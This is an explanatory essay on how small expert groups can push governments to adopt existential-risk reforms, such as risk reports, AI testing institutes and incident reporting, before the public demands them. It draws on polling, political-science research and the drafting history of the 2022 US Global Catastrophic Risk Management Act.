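# How a small group of experts can win institutional reforms on existential risk before the public demands them

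## Existential risk, expert minorities and what the public thinks

An existential risk is the chance of an outcome that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Such outcomes include extinction, a collapse with no recovery, and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overturn. US law uses the term more narrowly, for human extinction alone. Global catastrophic risk is broader and covers events severe enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. A pandemic that killed one person in ten and left the rest to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The threats usually cited are engineered pandemics, caused by pathogens altered in a laboratory; nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war; large asteroid impacts; and advanced AI that escapes human control.

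Few people study existential risks for a living. An expert minority is a small group with specialist knowledge that takes a risk more seriously than most voters and politicians do. It need not represent its whole field. When 1,321 AI researchers estimated in 2023 the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so some must have given figures far above the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares these estimates with those of 89 people who chose to hear Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue at Harvard that superhuman AI threatens extinction. Their median estimate, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, was 50% before the event and 70% after it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered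 their estimates and none raised them. Experts' estimates vary widely, so a legislator cannot settle the matter by asking what "the experts" think. But even 5% is a far higher chance of disaster than any government would accept from a dam, and a minority can use that figure to argue for precautions without first proving that the risk is higher.

An institutional reform is a lasting change to the bodies, duties or budgets of government, such as a law that requires ministries to assess catastrophic risks every few years. Other examples are advisory commissions, offices responsible for one named risk, protected budgets, narrow safety laws and representatives for future generations. A one-off purchase of vaccines is not an institutional reform because it is a single decision.

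In the United States a reform usually needs two laws. An authorisation permits or orders an activity, and a separate appropriation, normally annual, pays for it. Congress can order an agency to set up an office, name its director's duties and state how much it may spend, but the office will have no staff until an appropriation funds it. Congress can also stop funding an office that already exists. In 1995 it did this to its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had written some 750 studies for legislators since 1972, but it never repealed the act that created the office.

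### Why governments underinvest in rare disasters

If a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of striking in any given year, the chance of it striking during a four-year term is about 0.4%. A government that pays for protection will almost certainly leave office without a disaster to justify the expense, and a successor that cuts the programme will almost certainly suffer no consequences.

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill review political scientists' work on this short-termism and trace it to what politicians know, what they want and the institutions they work in. Some of the neglect is reasonable, because a policy's effects in fifty years are hard to predict and a careful official gives its distant benefits less weight. Better forecasts would reduce that discount. But people also neglect the future by mistake, since they respond more to vivid dangers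 than to abstract trends and use the recent past as a guide because it is easy to observe. John and MacAskill suggest that in early 2020 decision-makers may have assumed that the new coronavirus would behave like SARS and MERS, two earlier coronaviruses, when they could have used its own rate of spread and fatality rate.

Most people also prefer benefits sooner rather than later, and they favour themselves, their families and their communities over people who will be alive in 2200.

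Elections make the problem worse. Elected officials usually plan over two to five years, and they want benefits that voters can see before the next ballot and costs that fall after it. Protection against a rare catastrophe does the opposite, because it costs money now and most of the people it would save are not yet born and cannot vote (hence the proposals, covered in a later section, to give them a representative). Official estimates of what a law will cost or save typically stop after a few years or a decade, so they leave out a benefit in year thirty. Voters and officials who don't trust later governments to continue a long-term programme also have good reason to oppose funding it now, since it would fail if they stopped it.

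A further cause is that a country that prevents a pandemic or deflects an asteroid protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If it counts only the benefit to its own people, paying for a measure that protects everyone equally breaks even only when the worldwide benefit is about 25 times the cost. Each government can also hope that another will act first.

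Several of these causes have little to do with what voters want. A few well-placed people could fix problems such as a missing forecast, a ten-year limit on cost estimates or the lack of any official whose job is to think about asteroids, and they would not need to change anyone's vote. The electoral incentive is harder to overcome, and it is stronger for more expensive measures.

### Agreement and salience

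Pollsters can measure both opinion, which is the side people take on an issue when asked, and salience, which is how high the issue ranks among the things they care about. Opinion and salience can differ widely, as they do on existential risk.

Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Concern about AI has stayed broad since. AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans.

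Respondents give up nothing by saying yes to such a question, and the numbers shrink when they have to say what matters to them. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that in the same month only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, far below the cost of living and jobs. The share is smaller still when there is no list of answers to choose from. For Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, interviewers ask people to name the country's biggest problem in their own words. In autumn 2026 about 1% gave an answer that Gallup files under the advancement of computers and technology, its nearest category to AI. All three figures are fair measurements of the same public, but a politician who looks only at the eight in ten will expect a reward at the polls that may not exist.

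AI ranks much higher, though, when people are asked about the future rather than about today. GZERO Media (2026) reported a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

Messages about extinction appeal to the public less than messages about AI in general. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling, which gave each message a score relative to the others. Jobs came first, with children close behind. Existential risk came last overall and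 last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did better, chiefly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so the scale of a danger does not seem to put people off. Existential risk may do worse because an AI escaping human control is harder to picture than a bomb or a plague.

The test only ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show that the top one would get anybody to sign a petition. With three messages to a theme, one clumsy sentence can greatly lower the theme's average, as happened with mental health. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and so has a stake in which messages work. The paper's explanation is that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers they cannot relate to their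 own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they infer this from other fields, since nobody has run the experiment on AI. Worry about jobs also does not automatically become political. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) found a similar pattern in a June 2025 survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. 60% worried about what AI would do to human relationships and 57% about jobs, while 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic attachment to an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues read this as a public that sees AI as one part of a life that is becoming less secure. They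 conclude that campaigners must start from everyday harms, because politicians will not defy a powerful industry over an issue that the public ranks low. This is a serious objection to reform without public demand, but it depends on a powerful industry opposing the reform, which is true of AI regulation and much less true of asteroid detection.

### AI in the midterm elections of November 2026

The 2025 surveys already understate AI's place in American politics. The share of Americans who call it a policy priority is small, but according to Boudreau it more than doubled between December 2025 and September 2026. The increase came mostly from everyday concerns. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before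 the midterms*, report that 53% were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, and that many worried about data centres near where they live. Electricity prices may concern people more than jobs do. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% named higher power costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses.

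The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), described campaigns in both parties on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that candidates blamed on data centres. In Ohio, where data centres were an issue in the Senate race, voters who opposed building them nearby backed the Democratic winner, Sherrod Brown, according to exit polls from CBS News (2026). Brown also led among independents and people who rated the economy badly, so the exit polls cannot show how much data centres contributed to his win.

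Nationally, most of the roughly 80,000 voters surveyed by the Associated Press still named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to an AP story carried by WGAU, *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About four in ten named the economy and three in ten named democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues. The publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

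Some Americans worry about losing control of AI, but this is rarely their first concern. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main fear was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC survey 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. While that lasts, a proposal has some room to find support on both sides.

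### Where the other risks stand

No comparable shift has happened for the other dangers. In Gallup's autumn figures, fewer than one American in 200 named disease as the country's most important problem, six years after Covid-19 began. About 2% named war, but this was a year of war with Iran, so they may not have been thinking of nuclear war, let alone nuclear winter. Asteroids are the clearest case of a danger that people support work on but don't treat as a priority. The section on securing money covers the polling on them.

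Acting "before public attitudes shift" therefore means something different for each risk. Attitudes to AI have already partly shifted. Voters care about jobs, bills and children, so an expert who wants a duty to test for loss of control must now make the case during a heated debate about other things, which may help the measure or crowd it out. Public attention to pandemics rose with the last outbreak and then fell, and reformers are working in the interval before the next one. Nuclear winter also had a period of attention. Trippenbach and colleagues credit the 1983 television film *The Day After* with changing opinion on nuclear weapons, and suggest that it could do so because many viewers remembered bombed cities. Fewer people do now. Attitudes to asteroids may never shift unless one is found on course for Earth, and by then it could be too late to build anything that would stop it.

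## Deciding which reforms can pass without public demand

A small group of experts with a proposal has to decide whether to take it to officials and legislators now or spend years making voters care about it first. Going straight to officials and legislators is cheap and fairly quick, but it wins only what they will accept. A public campaign may win more, but it can take a decade, and the public may end up demanding something else. The better choice depends more on the proposal than on the danger it addresses. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Alan Jacobs explain much of why, although neither was writing about extinction.

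### Quiet politics

Quiet politics is policy-making on issues that few voters follow, where organised insiders decide most of the outcome. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, developed the idea from the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan adopted very different rules, and neither the party in power nor the coalition of interest groups explained the differences. Managers of large firms wanted different rules in different countries, and in all four they got what they wanted, often against substantial political opposition.

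Managers had this influence mainly because they had a strong lobbying operation and because legislators and reporters deferred to them on a technical subject that hardly anyone else had studied. Campaign donations mattered less. Managers could also frame the problem for politicians and join the committees that drafted the rules, as a review of the book, *Quiet politics* (2011), explains. In the book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Managers' advantages shrink once voters pay attention, because politicians then have a reason to take a position of their own and journalists have a reason to learn the details.

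Experts on pandemics or AI share one of the managers' advantages, which is knowing more than legislators. They can draft a clause, brief a committee's staff and answer questions at short notice. A legislator whose voters have no view on the subject may take their advice. These methods don't work only for companies. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, cites research on Denmark, where strong trade unions also do well by making deals out of public view. But a few dozen scientists don't speak for a large part of the workforce, as Danish unions do, so they can expect to win quietly only where no stronger insider objects or where companies disagree among themselves.

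Even then, two things can go wrong. Legislators may stop deferring to experts. Culpepper sees populist attacks on expertise as a threat to the whole method, and quotes the British politician Michael Gove's remark that people "have had enough of experts". Salience can also rise quickly. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, cite a March 2014 poll in which only 13% of British adults put Europe among their top three concerns for the next general election. Two years later the country voted to leave the European Union. A quiet reform with identifiable losers also becomes salient once somebody tells them they will lose. Morgan and Ibsen describe Danish labour agreements that union members rejected after the media and internal opponents pointed out who would lose by them.

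### Costs now, benefits later

Culpepper explains who wins when voters are not watching, but not why a government would spend anything on a benefit that arrives after it has left office. Jacobs calls such spending a policy investment in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), and studies it through the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. A government that raises pension contributions today so that a fund can pay out in forty years asks current workers and employers to accept a loss for a later gain.

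Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, summarises the conditions under which Jacobs expects governments to do this. Politicians need enough electoral safety to survive losing some votes. Political leaders need to agree broadly that the policy will work and that later politicians will not be able to exploit it. The organised groups that will bear the burden also need to prefer the policy to their other options, which usually include shifting the burden to somebody else.

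It is particularly hard to get agreement that a reform on existential risk will work, because nobody can observe a prevented catastrophe the way they can look up the balance of a pension fund. A reform can partly avoid this problem if it costs so little that politicians do not need to be sure of the benefit.

Later research supports Jacobs in part. Ogami (2024) reviewed 57 empirical and experimental studies of policy investment in *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*. Several suggest that electoral safety makes such investment easier. Petrol taxes in rich democracies are higher where elections are less competitive, and Swedish local politicians who feel safe in office see less conflict between investing for the future and winning votes. But US House Republicans who had won narrowly were more likely to support environmental measures near an election. The evidence on election timing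 is also mixed. Across 125 countries, ruling parties tended to produce fewer new environmental laws in the year before a legislative election, while a study of Canadian local politicians found no such reluctance about infrastructure.

Ogami's findings on how governments pay for investments are more useful to a reformer. In an experiment, Swedish local politicians were more willing to fund an investment from a budget surplus than through higher taxes or spending cuts. When governments in rich countries cut their budgets, they cut infrastructure and research more than education and childcare, probably because the benefits of education and childcare arrive sooner. Protection against a rare disaster is more like infrastructure in this respect, so a programme that needs a large sum every year is at risk the first time the budget is cut. Countries that regularly bring employers and unions into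 policy-making also invest more in climate policy and skills, perhaps because groups that lose from a policy can bargain for compensation. Most of this research concerns climate, infrastructure and education, so it may overstate the prospects for reforms on extinction risk, which is a harder case.

### Five questions for screening a proposal

Taken together, these findings suggest five questions to ask about a reform before choosing between insiders and the public.

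1. Who bears the cost, and are they organised? A cost spread thinly over all taxpayers rarely provokes a lobby, but the same sum charged to five companies probably will.
2. Is the cost visible to voters? They notice a tax rise or the loss of a popular product. They do not notice a few million dollars moved within a department's budget.
3. Does the reform need new legal powers? A power to inspect, fine or forbid normally needs a statute, and everyone who might face it has a reason to fight over the wording.
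4. Does the task fit an existing agency's mission? If so, the agency already has staff who understand the work and managers who would welcome the money. Otherwise reformers must create a new body or talk an agency into a job it does not want.
5. How many actors can block it? A bill in the US Congress usually has to get through committees, the House, a Senate where ending debate takes sixty of a hundred votes, and the president. A decision within a minister's existing authority needs one person.

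Counting the favourable answers is not enough, because one determined and well-organised opponent can outweigh all of them. When few people can block a reform, it is easier to pass but also easier to reverse. If a minister can create a body without anyone else's agreement, the next minister can usually close it the same way. Ogami describes research suggesting that parties invest more readily when they expect to keep some say in later governments, since they can then stop a successor from undoing the bargain.

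### Four proposals

The table applies the questions to four increasingly ambitious proposals: an official report on catastrophic risks every ten years, a public institute that tests AI models but cannot compel anyone, a legal duty on AI developers to report dangerous incidents, and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Proposal | Who pays | Visible to voters? | New legal powers? | Fits an existing agency? | Who can block it | Chance without public demand |
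|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-yearly risk report | Government departments, in staff time | No | Only a duty on government itself | Yes, emergency planning | Congress and the president | Good |
| Testing institute without powers | Taxpayers, and companies that volunteer | Barely | None | Yes, technical standards | The responsible minister and whoever controls the budget | Good |
| Compulsory incident reporting | AI developers | No | Yes, with penalties | Partly | Congress, the president and the courts | Uncertain |
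| Ban on superintelligence | AI developers, their investors and possibly users | Yes | Yes, very broad ones | No | Congress, the president and the courts | Very poor |

No group naturally opposes the risk report. Only an act of Congress can require later governments to produce it, but a sponsor can attach a short clause to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. Congress ordered such a report in 2022 through the annual defence bill. The report's weakness is that voters won't complain if an official who finds it inconvenient produces a poor one.

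A testing institute costs more, since it needs skilled staff and computing power. But a government can create one without legislation, as Britain did in 2023, and companies have little reason to resist an institute they can refuse to deal with. Some may welcome it, because it can save them embarrassment by finding a dangerous flaw before release. The institute's lack of powers makes it easy to create but leaves it dependent on the companies for access to their models.

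It is harder to say whether incident reporting can pass without public demand. It directly costs developers little, since they would investigate a serious failure anyway. They worry more about what follows a report, such as lawsuits, bad publicity and demands for further rules. They are few, rich and well organised, so if they united against the measure, they could probably stop it while voters weren't paying attention. But they might not unite. A company that already publishes its failures might prefer a law that makes its rivals do the same, and smaller firms have no reason to oppose a law that covers only the makers of the most powerful models. California adopted a reporting duty of this kind in 2025, so it can pass, though perhaps not everywhere and not in a strong form.

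Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to the Reason magazine article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill does badly on all five questions. The companies that would lose most have strong reasons to fight it, and if the article's headline is right, voters could lose products they use every day. Its sponsors would also have to answer the objection that developers abroad would continue their work.

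In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Ordinary users would hardly notice this ban, which removes one obstacle to passing it. It would still burden the same companies, because they already use AI in their own research. A bill like this needs public demand before it can pass, although introducing it early may help create that demand by forcing other politicians to take a position.

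The reforms that can pass without public demand are therefore roughly those that impose duties on government rather than on companies, with incident reporting a borderline case. The size of the danger matters surprisingly little. A law that orders officials to study human extinction is easier to pass than one that orders a company to file a form. More reforms can pass without public demand in asteroid detection, because even expensive work there faces no hostile industry, although it has to compete for funds.

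Good answers to all five questions are not enough to get a reform adopted. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens, and experts have argued for years that the law should require it. In mid-2026 the United States still had no such requirement. A reform without a strong opponent has a chance, but someone in government has to spend time on it.

### The case for building public support first

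Quiet politics also helps the AI industry, which has much more money and many more lobbyists than any group of worried scientists, so experts who rely on access to officials are competing where they are weakest. Without mass public pressure, Trippenbach and colleagues expect the technology lobby and a sympathetic Trump administration to produce faster development with little attention to risk, and they cite the administration's AI Action Plan as an example. They also point to new campaign groups that copy the cryptocurrency industry's methods and aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI. In Brussels, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and one was with academics.

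Experts may also win a reform that is worse than none. In 1997 a Dutch panel called the Peters Committee wrote a voluntary code of good practice for running companies. A former chief executive chaired it, and its members came from share-issuing companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam Stock Exchange, with none from the unions. Companies essentially ignored the code's forty recommendations, yet it took the place of a law that might have been passed. According to *Quiet politics*, the managers on the committee still got what they most wanted, which was to keep their defences against hostile takeovers.

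The same could happen with AI. A minister who has opened a testing institute can tell critics that the government is already dealing with the problem, and companies can cite their cooperation with the institute as a reason not to make testing compulsory. Companies might also accept a mild national law if it overrides stricter state laws. Experts may hold back criticism of a company whose permission they need for their work. If insiders leave extinction out of their proposals to sound respectable, officials who never hear the real reason for a reform will not defend it when it becomes inconvenient.

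Campaigners for mass politics can also draw on Culpepper, who argues that groups with few economic resources can win when they attract public attention. Morgan and Ibsen give a Swiss example. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, people learned how much the managers of failing companies had been earning. Campaigners launched an initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006 and collected the 100,000 signatures needed for a national vote. It passed in March 2013 with 67.9% in favour, despite opposition from business. Trippenbach and colleagues add that scholars credit nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. This is evidence that organised pressure can work, but it doesn't show how often such pressure fails, because the count leaves out groups that achieved nothing.

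Companies can also win political fights that get a lot of public attention. Swiss voters soundly rejected a higher inheritance tax after business associations warned that it would drive away investment and destroy small firms. German banks won looser EU capital rules by persuading other businesses and unions that the rules would reduce lending to small companies. AI developers could make similar arguments about jobs, growth and competition with China, and some might persuade even voters who dislike the developers.

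Public anger may also fail to produce the measures that experts care about. Under Viktor Orbán, Hungarian politics was loudly nationalist on immigration and culture, while the government kept making quiet deals with foreign carmakers. Similarly, a campaign built on American voters' main worries about AI could win laws on jobs, electricity bills and children, but leave the rules on loss of control to a few officials and lobbyists. Trippenbach and colleagues expect such worries to also create demand for wider safety measures, but they did not measure this in their message test.

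How much harm a weak reform does depends on what it replaces. Supporters of a voluntary institute lose little more than time if a strong law had no chance, but if public pressure was building towards such a law, the institute may weaken that pressure before the law passes. Reformers can reduce this danger by refusing any clause that blocks stricter rules later. They can also favour weak reforms that produce evidence, such as records of failed tests, that a later campaign can use.

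Insiders and campaigners also need each other more than this argument suggests. In an interview, *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, Culpepper compares scandals to earthquakes that suddenly draw public attention to obscure issues. Reform follows only if someone has a proposal to promote, a convincing story about who is to blame, and allies who can turn outrage into lasting rules. People who have spent years on quiet work are likely to have the proposal. Reformers have little reason to wait for a scandal before pursuing the risk report and the testing institute, but seeking the ban through insiders alone is unlikely to work. Incident reporting probably needs both insiders and campaigners, with a narrow bill ready and enough public interest to deter open opposition.

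### Whether a small group should steer policy on extinction

Even if quiet reform works, it may be wrong for a small group to pursue it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that people who study existential risk are too few and too alike to have privileged influence over everyone else's fate. Cremer and Kemp both worked in the field when they first published the argument in 2021, one at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the other at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

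Critics object partly to who the experts on existential risk are and who pays them. Most of these experts work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors fund much of the field. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation created by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Some donors also sit on the institutes' advisory boards.

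Cremer and Kemp's deeper complaint is about values. They say the field's most influential works combine three uncommon beliefs: that people should be free to become something more than human, that the best world has the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the distant future matter most. On that view, a world that stopped developing technology and lived in peace for a billion years would count as an existential catastrophe, which most people would find strange. Someone who thinks stagnation is a catastrophe will recommend research on making advanced AI safe, while others would prefer to delay or stop its development. Cremer and Kemp trace a recommendation for such safety research from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* to a 2021 report written for British policymakers.

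Cremer and Kemp also worry that the response to a danger can itself do harm. Fear of nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack, and to surround the weapons with secrecy that weakened democratic control. Fear of extinction could justify even more concentrated power and secrecy. They therefore want citizens to deliberate on the field's recommendations before governments adopt them, and say that having experts go straight to the powerful is "not a fair or safe way of traversing the precipice".

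Elected legislators decide whether to adopt what experts propose, but this only partly answers the objection, because quiet politics works precisely when legislators defer to experts and do not examine a proposal closely. A better answer is that the objection applies more to some reforms than to others. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, and they mainly object to wider ideas of humanity's potential and to drastic remedies. A ban or a surveillance system restricts what millions of people can do, whereas a public report on threats to human survival forces nobody to do anything, although whoever writes it still chooses which threats to include. The reforms that pass most easily without public demand are mostly the ones that least need public consent.

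Philosophers disagree about whether more democracy would make humanity safer. Cremer and Kemp think it would, because diverse groups can solve problems better than uniform ones and because ordinary voters will not accept extreme measures that risk their own lives. They add that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. Porter and Gibbons doubt it in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*. They argue that most voters know little about politics, have weak incentives to reason carefully about it and reward short-term benefits, which are serious handicaps in dealing with dangers that are complex, improbable and often remote.

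Part of the dispute concerns Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose that voters choose independently between a right and a wrong answer, each with a 60% chance of being right. A majority of 101 such voters will be right about 98% of the time, and larger groups do better still. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Porter and Gibbons think that voters probably fall below 50% on many difficult issues, including existential risk. They also note that elections rarely offer a choice on the subject. They reply that the evidence on famine and war compares democracies with today's authoritarian states, and that liberal institutions such as civil rights may explain the difference better than voting does.

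Porter and Gibbons conclude from this only that a theory of justice should permit experiments with systems that protect individual rights but do not give everyone an equal vote, because nobody knows whether any other system would do better. This gives little support to an expert minority that wants to avoid public scrutiny, and the experts also have no record of correct predictions about extinction.

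Reformers who want to act early can still adopt some safeguards. They can disclose who funds them, including who pays for any specialist they lend to a legislator's office or a government department. This lets a legislator notice when five apparently independent groups share a donor, though it does not make the advice neutral. An official panel can publish dissenting opinions alongside its main findings, so a minister can see when one member puts a risk at 1% and another at 30%. This helps only if whoever appoints the panel includes people who disagree.

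A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This addresses Cremer and Kemp's concern that emergency powers tend to become permanent. Sunset clauses make more sense for powers to restrict or monitor people than for a duty to write a report, because a legislature looking for savings could let the office that writes it lapse simply because no disaster happened in its first five years.

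A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary residents, picked by lot, who hear evidence from several sides, deliberate and make recommendations. Cremer and Kemp favour these assemblies and observe that citizens often become more concerned and more willing to act after deliberation. Assemblies on climate change have recommended wide-ranging policy changes and even laws against destroying ecosystems. Porter and Gibbons, from the opposite side, list government by lot among the systems worth trying, because members who never stand for re-election have less reason to favour the short term. Both sides could accept an assembly that only advises, since it takes away nobody's vote. But the organisers choose the question and the witnesses, and the government can ignore the recommendations. An assembly also takes months and costs money, which is hard to justify for a clause ordering a report every ten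 years but much easier for a ban on a widely used technology.

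## Requiring the government to assess the risk

The ten-yearly risk report, the easiest of the four proposals above, is an example of a reporting duty, in which a legislature orders a named official to study a danger and report the findings. Reporting duties are the easiest kind of reform to win. They give legislators and later campaigners an official document to cite, and they require someone in government to learn about a subject they might otherwise never study. But they reduce the danger only if a government acts on the findings.

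### What the law should specify

A reporting duty rarely takes up more than a few pages of a statute, and its wording affects how easily officials can satisfy it with a useless document.

Definitions matter because officials tend to interpret vague terms to suit their existing work. An emergency ministry told to study "major emergencies" will probably write about floods. A law that refers to human extinction, or to harm to civilisation worldwide, rules out that reading. Examples of threats help officials who are new to the subject, but they may treat the list as complete.

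The law should make one official responsible for the assessment, because when several departments share a duty, each can wait for the others. A president can command every department but will delegate the work, while an agency head may give it real attention but cannot make other departments, such as the defence ministry, cooperate. A deadline gives legislators a date to ask for the report, but missing it seldom carries a penalty, so the deadline works only if someone asks.

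Requiring the government to repeat the assessment keeps the duty in force after its sponsors retire and lets readers compare each report with the last. Ten years is a reasonable interval for asteroids, which hit the Earth at about the same rate every decade, but it is far too long for AI. A law could require a full report every ten years and a short annual update on the risks that change quickly.

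A list of required contents makes it harder for the government to leave out awkward matters, such as how likely a disaster is and whether its own plans would work. Outside experts supply knowledge that ministries lack, and a public version lets other experts find mistakes. Secret material can go in a separate annex.

The law also needs to require specific steps after the report, each with its own deadline. These can include a plan, an exercise to test the plan, a budget request and a written reply to each recommendation.

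### How the American duty became law

The United States created a duty of this kind with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, and Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the bill on 23 June 2022. They were well placed to advance it, since Peters chaired the committee that would examine it and Portman led the committee's Republicans. Portman was also about to retire, so he did not face re-election.

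The committee approved the bill on 3 August by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the written report that accompanied the bill, lists six Democrats and four Republicans as present, including Republicans as different as Mitt Romney and Josh Hawley. In a few short paragraphs arguing for the bill, it lists some dangers, concedes that such events are unlikely and hard to foresee, and concludes that the government should prepare better. It does not estimate how likely any catastrophe is, so the senators evidently did not need an estimate to approve a study.

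The committee filed this report on 13 December. Ten days later the measure became law as about six pages of the annual defence bill.

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expected the bill to have no effect on direct spending and to change revenues by less than $500,000 over ten years. Direct spending is money that flows automatically under permanent law, as pensions do, so these estimates left out the bill's main costs, which were officials' time, a research contract and a national exercise. Annual appropriations would have to cover those, and the office stated that it had not estimated them. It also found that the bill placed no obligations on companies or state governments. Senators could therefore support the bill without opposing anybody, but they didn't know how much money the work would need, and the Act provides no money for it.

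### What Congress removed

The bill changed twice before it became law. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) contains both the original text and the committee's revision, and the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes, contains the version Congress enacted.

| | As introduced, June 2022 | Committee's bill, August 2022 | Enacted law, December 2022 |
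|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The president, supported by an interagency committee | The same | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with the head of the emergency agency |
| How often | Once | Every ten years | Every ten years |
| Forecast of rising or falling risk | 30 years ahead | 30 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report on whether the government itself could keep working | Yes | Yes | No |
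| Unclassified report and public strategy | Yes | Yes | No such requirement |
| Strategy for helping survivors | Due within a year | No deadline | No deadline |

The largest loss was the interagency committee. The president would have had to set it up within 90 days, co-chaired by a senior presidential representative and a deputy head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The committee would have given the subject a permanent place in government and a link to the White House. Under the enacted law, the Secretary only has to coordinate with people chosen by a long list of officials, from the national security adviser to the head of NASA. The list no longer includes the Director of National Intelligence, which is consistent with the removal of the intelligence review.

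Section 825 further limits the Secretary by granting no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The Secretary can ask the Department of Energy what it would do after a nuclear war, but the Act provides no power to make the department answer or change its plans. This probably made the measure easier to pass, because no department had to give up any control. It also left the Secretary responsible for a strategy that depends on departments the Secretary does not run.

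The committee had already made a less obvious but more damaging change. The original bill required a strategy for helping survivors within a year of enactment. The August revision made the strategy an annex to the government's standing disaster plans and set no deadline for it. Under the U.S. Code, FEMA must hold an exercise within a year of the annex, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. If nobody writes the annex, neither deadline takes effect.

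The annex would be hard to write because planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, state and local governments are barely working, and the armed forces are too busy fighting to help much. Most disaster plans assume help from an undamaged region, so this one would need new thinking. That need is a good reason to require the annex, but it might also lead officials to put the work off if they have no deadline.

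### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security hired RAND, a large non-profit research organisation, to carry out the assessment. The law set a deadline of 23 December 2023. RAND announced the result in its newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the deadline, although the department may have sent Congress a copy earlier.

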